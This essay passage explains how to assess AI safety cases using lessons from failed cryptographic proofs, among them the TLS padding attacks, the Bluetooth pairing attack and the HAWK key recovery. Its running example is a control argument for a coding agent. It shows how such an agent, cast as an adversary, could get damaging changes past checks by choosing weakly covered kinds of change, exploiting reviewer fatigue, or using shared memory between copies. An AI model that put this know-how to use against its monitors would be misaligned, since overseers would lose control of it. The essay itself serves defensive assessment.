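Attention from outside researchers does not help much if they are studying other questions. Minematsu and Inoue list six earlier studies of the OCB family by other researchers, which covered attacks that use very large amounts of data, misuse, and improvements to the assumptions or bounds. OCB2's reputation grew while the faulty step remained. An assessor who hears that experts have reviewed a safety case should therefore ask which inferences they checked. Safety assessors may also have little time, since a product release can impose a deadline as a conference does.

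### What AI reviewers find and what they miss

AI models can now read proofs that few people have time to read. One success involved a SNARG, a very short certificate that lets anyone confirm the result of a long computation without repeating it. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a SNARG for NP, a very broad class of problems. They said its security depended only on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied problem about solving equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers had wanted such a result for decades.

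In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Guan, Yogev and Woodruff describe how a Google model found a gap in a construction that uses random choices to compress a long proof into a short digest. The definition required two proofs that agree on certain parts to have the same digest for every random choice, but the construction achieved this only with high probability. The gap was fatal because the security argument relied on the digest being unique, and an adversary could look for the rare choices where it was not.

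The researchers had told the model to act as an adversarial reviewer, criticise its own review twice, and mark every unproved step. The model also raised less relevant objections, so two outside cryptographers had to confirm that this one was right. The authors accepted it and, according to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, later dropped the main claim but kept other parts of the work.

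A second discovery came from an attack on KINDI, a method of sending a secret key that its designers submitted to a competition run by the US standards institute NIST. In many such schemes, the receiver encrypts the decrypted result again and compares it with the ciphertext that arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) report in *CryptanalysisBench* that the AI model Claude Mythos 5 showed the lemma is false because slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key. The model used this to recover the receiver's secret key.

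Nobody had to trust the model's reasoning about KINDI, because a program could rerun the attack against fresh keys. A proof gap can also weaken a system, as it did here when the designers relied on the false lemma to remove a safeguard. A company could make the same mistake by citing its safety argument as a reason to drop a check on its coding agent.

These successes do not show how often AI reviewers accept a false proof. The measured rates vary greatly with the method. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary AI checkers missed every flaw in a set of ten invalid proofs. A system that had to verify every step found the fatal flaw in all ten and passed eight of eleven valid proofs. But ten proofs is a small sample. A checker that misses a quarter of all flaws would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

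Other measurements also show that AI checkers tend to accept too much. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a checker that disagreed with a stronger AI judge on 17 solutions. Manual inspection showed that the checker was wrong on 13, and in ten of these it had accepted a bad solution, often one that was incomplete but heading in a plausible direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of AI verifiers, cites a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% on a set of mathematics problems, though that test covered answers rather than proofs. The survey also reports that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A company that asks nine models to approve its safety case therefore learns much less than it would from nine independent reviewers.

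False alarms seem to be a smaller problem, at least on scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly wrong. An objection from an AI reviewer is therefore usually worth reading, but the absence of objections is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that a checker would miss an error it shares with the author, such as a flawed lemma.

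### What a machine-checked proof settles

A stricter method is to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean or EasyCrypt, so that a program can check every step. The check settles whether the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. People still have to judge whether the theorem, definitions and axioms are the right ones.

An axiom in Lean is a statement that the program accepts without proof. A theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, directly or indirectly, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in its review of one verified system. A reviewer should therefore begin by listing these axioms.

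The theorem may also differ from what readers expect. In 2006, researchers announced that a program had essentially reconstructed Bellare and Rogaway's proof for hashed RSA-style signatures. Koblitz and Menezes report that the computer's version contained no reduction. It formalised an informal argument and left out the simulation of the forger's exchanges with the signer, which is the central part of the original proof.

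Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, examined a more serious case. Line-Point Zero-Knowledge (LPZK) is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that proves it. A team had verified a version in EasyCrypt and used it to generate code that they described as high-assurance. Oechsner and colleagues found three problems:

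- The machine-checked proof of soundness, the property that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, was incorrect. An attacker could make honest verifiers accept false statements.
- The formal description of zero knowledge, the property that the verifier learns nothing else, was deficient. It allowed a verifier to recover the prover's secret.
- The handwritten proof behind the EasyCrypt version had a gap of its own. On some readings of the protocol and its claims, a malicious verifier could learn the secret.

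A user who saw only that EasyCrypt had accepted the proof would have missed all three. Verified software can also fail because of the unverified code around it, which is where Kobeissi (2026) found most of the thirteen vulnerabilities in one study. Machine checking still helps because it lets human reviewers concentrate on the definitions, the axioms and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

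Many authors have not written formal proofs because of the effort involved. *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?* (Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) still found the work prohibitively hard in many cases. AI is reducing that effort, and zkSecurity reports that one of its staff used AI models to formalise a colleague's recent paper in Lean.

### Checking a safety case written in prose

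AI safety cases are written in ordinary language, so a proof checker cannot process them directly. A word can also change its meaning between one page and the next, as "plaintext awareness" did between two papers. But an assessor can still check the argument one step at a time:

1. Number every inference, meaning every place where the text moves from some statements to a new one. Words such as "so" and "therefore" often mark these places.
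2. Under each number, write the premises and the conclusion, and keep the meaning of each word fixed throughout.
3. Ask someone who did not write the argument to describe a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a related method for mathematics, dividing a proof into blocks, each with a statement of what it proves. In its test set, mathematicians had refereed 16 proofs written by AI systems and found 24 errors across 13 of them.

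Suppose the coding company offers this argument:

> Our testers made 500 damaging changes, and the checks caught 495. A damaging change by the agent therefore has at most a 1% chance of getting through. The first change that anyone identifies as damaging ends the deployment, so the agent cannot try again after a failure. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of winning during the year.

The argument contains three inferences.

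| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Premises true, conclusion false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checks caught 495 of the testers' 500 damaging changes | Any damaging change has at most a 1% chance of getting through | The testers made ten changes of each of fifty kinds, and all five misses were of one kind |
| 2 | The first change that anyone identifies as damaging ends the deployment | The agent cannot try again after a failure | A reviewer rejects a damaging change as an ordinary bug, and the agent carries on |
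| 3 | The conclusions of inferences 1 and 2 | The agent has at most a 1% chance of winning during the year | None: this step follows |

Inference 1 uses an average where it needs a maximum. The checks missed 1% of all changes but half of the changes of one kind, and an adversary can choose which kind to make. The SNARG proof had a similar gap, because a property held for most random choices but not for those an adversary might look for.

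Inference 2 uses "caught" in two senses. In the test, a change was caught if the checks rejected it, but under the company's rule, a change is caught only if somebody identifies it as damaging. The test and the rule may both be sound, but they are mismatched, much like the two parts of the OCB2 proof.

The difference can be large even if inference 1 is correct. Suppose reviewers recognised 95 of the 495 rejected changes as damaging and sent the other 400 back as ordinary bugs. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of ending the deployment, and an 80% chance of leaving the agent free to try again. Over many attempts, the agent's chance of succeeding is 0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.01/0.2, or 5%, which is five times what the company claimed.

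A reviewer who checked only inference 3 would have found nothing wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how a single false intermediate claim can leave the rest of a proof "locally valid but globally unsound".

The company can repair inference 2 by changing its rule to end the deployment whenever the checks reject a change that would have exposed customers' data, whatever the reviewer thought had caused it. Or it can keep the rule and claim 5%, if it can also repair inference 1. These repairs correspond to the first two outcomes on Koblitz and Menezes's list. Inference 1 needs the added premise that no kind of damaging change gets through more than 1% of the time. Ten attempts at each kind are far too few to support this premise, and the testers may not have thought of every kind.

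Someone who tries hard enough can find a situation like this for almost any inference from a test to a deployment, because no finite test logically guarantees what will happen later. The search is still useful because each situation reveals a missing premise. Once the company adds that premise, the inference is valid, and the assessor can ask what evidence supports the premise. Fujisaki and colleagues similarly repaired the OAEP proof by stating a stronger assumption, which turned out to hold for RSA if the original one did.

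A search that finds no gaps is only as reliable as the person or AI model that did it. Some arguments are so tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, and researchers on AI debate call these obfuscated arguments. An assessor who cannot restate an inference with its premises should therefore count it as a gap and leave the developer to supply the missing reasoning.

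## Comparing the formal description with the deployed system

A product can be insecure even if its security proof is correct, because the proof covers only a simplified description of the system. That description leaves out details to keep the proof manageable, and an attacker may be able to exploit one of them. This happened twice with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

### TLS: two proofs and two attacks

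TLS grew out of an older protocol called SSL. For many years, one common way of protecting a message in TLS had three steps:

1. The sender uses a secret key to compute a tag, as with HMAC, and places it after the message.
2. The sender adds padding so that everything fits into blocks of 8 or 16 bytes. The padding is p + 1 copies of the byte p, so it can be 0, or 1 1, or 2 2 2.
3. The sender encrypts the blocks x₁, x₂, … in what is called CBC mode. Each ciphertext block is cᵢ = E(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ), where E is a cipher such as AES and c₀ is a starting block.

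The receiver decrypts the blocks, removes the padding and checks the tag. If the padding or the tag is wrong, the receiver rejects the message and ends the session.

Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, showed that computing the authentication tag before encrypting is unsafe with some otherwise secure ciphers, but proved that it is safe with CBC. He concluded that "current practical implementations" of SSL that use CBC "are safe". His formal description assumed that every message filled a whole number of blocks, so it needed no padding, and that each message had a fresh random starting block. Real implementations padded their messages and reused the last encrypted block of one message as the starting block of the next.

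The padding led to an attack within two years. Suppose an attacker has intercepted cᵢ and wants the last byte of xᵢ. The attacker sends the receiver a made-up block r followed by cᵢ, and the receiver decrypts cᵢ to xᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ r. A last byte of 0 counts as valid padding, so the attacker tries up to 256 values for the last byte of r until the padding is valid. The last byte of xᵢ is then the XOR of the last bytes of cᵢ₋₁ and r. If those are 5A and 3B in hexadecimal, for example, the secret byte is 61, the code for the letter "a". The attacker can recover the rest of the block in the same way, working backwards.

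The attacker also has to learn whether the padding was valid, but TLS encrypted its error messages. However, the software checked the tag only if the padding was valid, so it rejected bad padding sooner. In *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues measured average response times of 21.6 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.6 for a bad tag. Every error ended the session, so they attacked an email program that kept logging in with the same password. About 166 sessions gave them a 50% chance of recovering an eight-letter password from a dictionary, and the attack took less than an hour in a typical setting.

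Krawczyk's theorem remained true. He had warned that harmless-looking changes to the encryption could make it insecure, and his example of an unsafe cipher relied on an attacker who watches whether the receiver rejects altered messages. The other simplification also caused trouble in 2011, when an attack called BEAST exploited the reused starting blocks, as Koblitz and Menezes recount.

Under TLS 1.1 (2006), receivers were supposed to treat a message with bad padding as if it had no padding, and still check its tag. According to the standard, this left a small timing difference that was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

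Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, in *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), then analysed a more faithful description of TLS that included the padding. They found a new weakness that let an attacker tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO" when the tags were short and the messages had extra padding. For longer tags, they proved that the scheme was secure if the attacker could not tell why the receiver had rejected a message. They warned that their results might not hold without this condition.

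Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that real software did not meet the condition, using the small timing difference that the standard had dismissed. If a decrypted message has 64 bytes, including a 20-byte tag, the receiver computes the tag over the remaining bytes plus 13 bytes of header. The hash function needs one fewer step if that total is 55 bytes or less.

| Padding that the receiver finds | Bytes that the receiver hashes |
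|---|---|
| Malformed, so treated as absent | 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 |
| One valid byte | 56 |
| Two or more valid bytes | 55 or fewer, which saves a step |

The saved step takes a few hundred clock cycles. AlFardan and Paterson detected this difference in time over a local network by averaging many measurements. Their basic attack needed about 8 million (2²³) sessions to recover one block. They estimated that malicious code in a victim's browser would reduce this to about 8,000 sessions per byte. They did not consider the attacks a significant danger to ordinary users, but every implementation they examined was vulnerable to some version of them.

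On a web page about the attack, AlFardan and Paterson agreed that TLS had recently been proved secure, but explained that TLS software did not satisfy the proof's assumption, even when programmers followed the standard's advice. The assumption was hard to satisfy because it ruled out every way of learning the cause of a rejection, including ways that nobody had measured. The 2018 version of TLS dropped CBC mode.

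### Bluetooth: half of a public key

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange public keys and compute a shared secret key. In one mode, each device then displays a six-digit number computed from the public keys, and the user confirms that the numbers match. If an attacker secretly replaces the keys, the numbers should differ. The designers wanted the attacker to have only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

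In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell gave what he called "a rigorous proof" that this mode is secure under appropriate assumptions about its cryptographic functions. A Bluetooth public key is a point on an elliptic curve, with coordinates x and y. Lindell's description treated each key as a single object and used all of it to compute the six digits, whereas real devices used only x.

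Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, exploited this difference in 2018:

1. The attacker intercepts both public keys and changes their y-coordinates to 0. The displayed numbers still match, because x is unchanged.
2. Each device multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, which means adding the point to itself that many times. The altered point is not on the agreed curve, but the formulas for adding points never use the curve's constant term, so the calculation goes ahead.
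3. A point with y = 0 added to itself gives the zero element. An even secret number therefore produces zero, and an odd one produces the altered point again.
4. If both secret numbers are even, which happens 25% of the time, both devices use a key derived from zero. The attacker knows this key and can read everything they send.

A 25% chance is 250,000 times the designers' target. An attacker who also alters later messages can raise it to 50%. In Lindell's version of the protocol, the displayed numbers would almost certainly have differed.

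Devices could have stopped the attack by checking that each received point lay on the curve. The standard listed this check as one of three optional defences against an older attack. Most manufacturers instead changed the device's secret number periodically, which does not help against an attack that needs only one pairing. Biham and Neumann (2019) report that the manufacturers patched their products and that the Bluetooth specification has changed.

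The missing coordinate was one of several differences. Fischlin and Sanina note in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that Lindell assumed fresh public keys for every pairing, whereas the standard lets devices reuse them. Lindell also studied only one pairing mode, in isolation. In a later attack, the adversary runs a different mode with each device and gets the user to type a number shown on one device into the other. Separate proofs about each mode do not cover this attack.

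Fischlin and Sanina therefore used a description closer to the real system and proved a weaker claim about it, that later connections are secure if no attacker interferes with the first one. A developer whose safety argument does not match the deployed system can likewise describe that system more accurately and claim less about it.

### When the proved property is not enough

An attack can also succeed without violating anything the proof established. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that when a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on a key through a handshake, the key stays secret and each side can confirm the other's identity. KRACK, an attack on this handshake that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, left both properties intact.

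The attacker blocks the phone's final message in the handshake, so the router resends its previous message. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter, so the phone starts repeating streams it has already used. If two packets P₁ and P₂ use the same stream S, then (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂, and an attacker who knows one packet can read the other without learning the key. The handshake proof did not cover when the phone should install the key, but secure encryption depended on the counter never repeating under the same key.

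The standard definition of security for digital signatures, from 1984, has a similar limitation. Under it, an attacker succeeds only by forging a signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes describe an online lottery in which Alice signs her chosen number and later claims the prize with her public key. For some signature schemes, Bob can create a key of his own under which Alice's signature is also valid, and claim her winnings. The definition does not count this as an attack because Bob has not forged a signature on a new message. In 2015, researchers found a flaw of this kind in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites. The flaw would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site, but the developers fixed it before release.

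Koblitz and Menezes point out that signers could have prevented the standard attacks of this type by including their public key in the message, with receivers checking that it is there. No proof under the 1984 definition needs this simple extra rule, so a designer might leave it out to save time, as KINDI's designers did with their check.

### Verified libraries and their boundaries

Machine-checked proofs can apply to the program's code itself, which narrows the gap between the formal description and the deployed system, but they usually cover only part of the software. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification missed in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that include formally verified code.

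Nine were in unverified code. One was a byte-order error on some platforms that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a missing mandatory check in a key exchange, and a third let a counter overflow, so a number meant to be used only once was repeated. These resemble the mistakes behind the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi attacks.

The other four were in verified specifications and proof code. They included a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the program converts data into bytes. A specification for multiplication was also wrong, which undermined the proofs that relied on it.

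Writing for Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, Bhargavan (2026) makes a limited claim for its methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He says verification eliminates whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, but users still have to trust the compiler, the verification tools and any unverified code. His evidence comes partly from HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code, though it is little more than 1% of the total. This suggests that verification works well where developers apply it.

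In February 2026, Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The June revision of Kobeissi's paper lists at least four bugs inside the verified boundary. Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree that users need to know exactly what the proofs cover, and Cryspen began revising its documentation that February. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, and reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document the scope of their proofs and how they rerun them.

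A tool that translates code before verifying it may also fail to flag security gaps. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five programs that each contained a security gap, yet all five passed their tests and went through Cryspen's translation tool without warnings. Honest programmers might introduce such gaps only rarely, but an assessor cannot rely on that if the programmer is the adversary, as in a control argument.

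### What descriptions of AI deployments leave out

An AI deployment includes people and changes more often than a communication standard, so a formal description of the coding agent's deployment is likely to leave out at least five things.

Engineers may give the agent new tools after the assessment. In the game, the agent can change only the files for its current task. That is no longer true of the deployed agent if the company later connects it to the system that installs software updates. The new tool may have passed its own security review, but so had each of the Bluetooth pairing modes that turned out to be insecure in combination. Someone has to consider what the agent can do with all its tools together.

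Memory can connect sessions that the argument treats as separate. The company assumed that copies of the agent could not exchange messages during the year. Suppose it now gives them a shared notebook so that they don't have to relearn the code for every task. The copies can leave messages for each other in the notebook, which removes one of the argument's limits on the adversary, but the engineers who add it may see it only as a way to save time.

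Human reviewers get tired. The agent's 100,000 tasks a year come to 400 on each of 250 working days, or 40 for each of ten reviewers. If the reviewers in the company's test checked only ten changes a day, their results may not apply to this workload. Suppose reviewers miss 1% of damaging changes during the first six hours of a shift and 3% during the last two. The average is 1.5%, but a worst-case argument has to use 3% unless the company can show that the agent has no influence over when reviewers see its work. A description that gives reviewers one fixed success rate leaves out this difference, much as the 2011 TLS proof assumed that all rejections look alike.

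Updating the model replaces the adversary in the game, so even an update that the developer calls minor ends that game. Updates to an AI system that helps the reviewers also matter, because the company tested the old version.

Some harms fall outside the stated definition. The agent wins the game only if released software gives outsiders access to customers' data. Deleting the data, or sending it out before any release, would not count. Either could happen even if the company's argument were sound, just as the Wi-Fi key stayed secret during the KRACK attacks.

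### Drawing the boundary

A larger formal description does not always solve the problem. Cryptographers have tried to include physical leaks, such as timing and power use, by assuming that an attacker learns at most some fraction of the secret key, perhaps half. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit for a real device, and that protocols designed around it become more complicated and harder to protect. They recommend specific countermeasures instead. However, analysing the padding in TLS revealed a real weakness that the simpler description had left out. A detail is worth including when its behaviour can be stated accurately, and otherwise should be listed as something to check.

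An assessor can draw up that list in five steps:

1. Describe the system as it actually runs, using its settings, code, logs and staff rotas. The safety case should not be the only source, because it may repeat the developer's simplifications. Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange*, worked from both the messaging app's specifications and its source code, and documented where their description differed from reality.
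2. Compare this with the formal description line by line. Where they conflict, the developer has to change the system, correct the description or weaken the claim.
3. For every detail that the description omits, ask what the adversary could observe, change or cause through it. The padding in TLS seems harmless until someone asks what an attacker could learn from the receiver's response to it.
4. Give each omitted item an owner, who is a named person with the authority to stop a change. Record what evidence the owner must collect and how often.
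5. List the changes that void the argument, and state what the company must do when one occurs.

For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Item outside the description | Owner | Evidence | Change that voids the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Head of platform engineering | Nightly comparison of live permissions with the approved list | Any new tool or wider permission |
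| Memory between tasks | Engineer responsible for storage | Monthly search for places where one task can leave data for another | Any storage that tasks share |
| Reviewers' workload | Review manager | Daily counts, and a repeat of the original test at normal workload every quarter | More changes per reviewer than in the test |
| Versions of the agent and of the reviewers' AI tools | Release manager | Comparison of the running versions with those tested | Any new version |
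| Harms outside the definition | Chief risk officer | A separate assessment of each harm | None, because the claim never covered them |

An owner needs evidence rather than a general impression. The TLS 1.1 standard recorded the remaining timing difference but relied on the belief that it was too small to matter. Other researchers who noticed the same difference around the time of the 2013 attack also dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

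The assessor can check the list by choosing past tasks at random and comparing what happened with the description. If 5% of tasks differ from the description, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare exceptions that an adversary might seek out, so they cannot replace the checks on permissions and storage.

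Cryspen reruns its proofs whenever someone changes the code, and accepts the change only if they still work. The coding company can automate part of this by blocking any new permission not on the approved list. But it cannot repeat a month of human testing for every small update. If too many kinds of change void the assessment, engineers will have a reason to describe changes as routine, and managers will grant exceptions. The company could instead sort changes in advance into those that need only an owner's approval and those that require a new assessment. A new colour scheme for the review screen might need only approval, while a new version of the agent always needs an assessment.

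The company also has to decide what to do between a change that voids the argument and the next assessment. It can delay the change, return to the last assessed configuration, or carry on without claiming the 1% figure. If it adds the shared notebook on 1 July and keeps the agent running, customers need to know that the old argument covers the deployment only through 30 June, not for the rest of the year.

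## Testing the assumptions the argument rests on

A safety argument with valid steps and an accurate description of the system can still reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. Naor explained in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that almost every interesting task in cryptography needs some problem to be hard, and that researchers have to assume this hardness because they can't yet prove it. But they can choose which problems to rely on, and some choices are much better than others.

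### What makes an assumption good

Naor imagines two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob that she has designed a signature scheme with a new trapdoor function and a new hash function. When Bob asks what assumption its security depends on, she answers that producing a new valid signature is hard, even for someone who has seen many others. This only restates the claim that her scheme is secure, so Bob learns nothing from a proof that starts from it.

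The proof for hashed RSA signatures rests on a better assumption, that inverting RSA is hard. Inverting RSA is a simpler problem than forging signatures, and mathematicians can study it without knowing the signature scheme. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, make this independence their governing principle. Koblitz and Menezes quote their warning that cryptography could end up with proofs where "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure".

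It also has to be possible to refute an assumption. Naor asks whether someone could publish a challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, and how much work checking a solution would take.

| Grade | What the judge has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Publish a short challenge and check a short answer | Factoring large numbers is hard |
| Falsifiable | Publish a long list of problems and check an answer | Inverting RSA is hard |
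| Somewhat falsifiable | Run the challenger's program, perhaps many times | A particular signature scheme or block cipher is secure |
| None of these | Nobody knows how to tell whether the challenger has won | Whoever outputs a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent behind them |

The list in the second row has to be long because an adversary may succeed only rarely. If someone can invert RSA for one key in a million, the assumption may already be false, but a challenge with a single key would almost certainly not reveal this. The judge would need to publish about a million keys. Naor found a shorter challenge for factoring. The judge publishes a hash function and a target value, and accepts any product of two primes of the right size that hashes to the target. Many numbers qualify, so the challenger can look for one that is easy to factor.

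In the last row, the adversary receives g and h, where h is g raised to a secret power, and outputs gᶻ and hᶻ. The assumption is that for every program that does this, there is another that also outputs z. To refute the assumption, someone would have to show that no such second program exists, which they cannot do just by printing pairs, however many.

Finally, an assumption gets tested only if somebody has a reason to attack it. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a researcher who solves an odd problem that only one security proof uses may have broken only the proof. The designers can reply that their scheme is unbroken and publish a new proof from a slightly different problem, which makes the researcher's work irrelevant. Koblitz and Menezes therefore prefer problems that are equivalent to breaking the scheme. Such a problem can still be simpler than the scheme. For example, anyone who can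 invert RSA can forge hashed RSA signatures, and the reduction shows that anyone who can forge the signatures can invert RSA.

### Multilinear maps

Koblitz and Menezes list eleven assumptions that ran into trouble, most of which were refuted. The designers of one encryption scheme relied on a new assumption about quadratic equations to claim that breaking it would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. In 2001, Claus Schnorr identified a problem about systems of linear equations that must be hard for his blind signatures to stay secure when a signer runs several sessions at once. It took twenty years for someone to publish a fast solution.

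The most far-reaching case on the list concerns multilinear maps. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each of two parties combines its own secret with the other's public number to get a shared key. A multilinear map would let a larger group do this in one round. Each member publishes an encoding of a secret number, and anyone can multiply encodings, but only up to one fewer than the number of members. A member can multiply the others' encodings and then use its own secret directly to reach the product of all the secrets, which an outsider with only the encodings cannot do.

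Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi gave the first approximate construction of multilinear maps in 2013. Cryptographers soon used the maps for many other tasks, including obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The main assumption was that an outsider cannot tell the product of all the secrets from a random value. For the group key exchange, this is little more than the claim that outsiders learn nothing about the key. The 2013 paper and three others each relied on a different variant of the assumption, and other researchers refuted all four variants. Their attacks also led to attacks on several obfuscation schemes.

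Having four variants gave users little protection, since all four were new and few people had studied any of them.

### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its secret key is a 2 × 2 matrix B with determinant 1. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with its rows and columns swapped and any complex numbers conjugated. For example, if B has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), Q has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Q determines the lengths of B's columns and the angle between them, but not their directions. Anyone who finds a matrix B′ with B′\*B′ = Q can sign. Finding one is easy in this example, but each entry of a real HAWK matrix stands for 512 or 1,024 whole numbers.

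The designers assumed that nobody could recover B from Q. To prove that HAWK resists forgery, they also assumed that someone who has seen many short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points) cannot find another. The second assumption is close to assuming that forgery itself is hard. In 2024, Luo and colleagues broke it using a symmetry of the lattice, and the HAWK team amended the definition to exclude this symmetry. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) says that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while "the concrete hardness foundation became less clean".

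Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a further symmetry could recover keys much faster, leaving about half as many bits of security. They regarded their work as support for the amended definition, though attackers could also learn from it to look for such a symmetry.

NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (14 May 2026) lists HAWK among the candidates that advanced after 18 months of evaluation. NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's key-recovery assumption, and two attacks followed within eleven weeks.

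The first came from *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), which described a method that would recover keys in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the key, if four unproved statements about numbers were true. Saarinen spent two days implementing much of it with AI models. His trials succeeded 17 times out of 2,467 in dimension 8 and never in 51 attempts in dimension 16. The second result alone shows little, because 51 attempts would usually all fail even at the dimension 8 rate. But a quantity that governs the number of attempts needed grew from about 242 to about 87,330 when the dimension doubled. On 30 June, Nelson and colleagues conceded that their fourth statement was not enough and that the method appears to be slower than polynomial. Attacks also rest on assumptions, and an assessor should check them in the same way.

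The second attack worked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out its three steps:

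1. The entries of B are polynomials in a fixed number ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns B into another matrix, τ(B). The attacker looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), which supplies the missing symmetry.
2. V satisfies linear equations that the attacker can write down from the public key. Their solutions form a lattice with half the dimension of the original one, and V is among its shortest vectors.
3. The attacker searches this smaller lattice for V, then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn V into a working key.

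| Version | Earlier estimate of the cost of recovering a key | Cost with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small challenge version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack on the challenge version needs about 67 million times fewer operations than the earlier estimate, and a program recovers its keys in a few hours on one server. The two larger versions still cannot be broken in practice, and no deployed system used HAWK. The designers nevertheless withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they had confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which determines how much work a lattice attack takes. Larger keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK too inefficient to compete.

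Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) gives the designers' account. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent believes only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The AI model may therefore have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Ducas also says that HAWK's particular design failed, not the underlying mathematics. An assessor could have seen warning signs before the attack, because the key-recovery assumption was new, few schemes had a use for it, and the team had already amended its companion assumption.

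### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three months later, a much older and simpler assumption turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n variables must each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. A stronger version was that, as the conditions get longer, no method does substantially better than trying every combination.

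On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of both versions. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reports that the refutation came with a proof that the program Lean has checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input.

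This was a good assumption by the criteria above. It fits in a sentence, it doesn't depend on any particular scheme, a single algorithm is enough to refute it, and researchers had good reason to want faster methods for 3-SAT. An assumption with these qualities can still be false, but people are more likely to find out if it is.

Researchers assumed one of the two versions in many proofs that other problems are hard. The stronger hypothesis, for example, implied that no program can compute the edit distance between two texts of length n (the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other) in far fewer than n² steps. The basic hypothesis implied similar limits on finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. These limits may still exist, but the proofs no longer give researchers a reason to believe in them.

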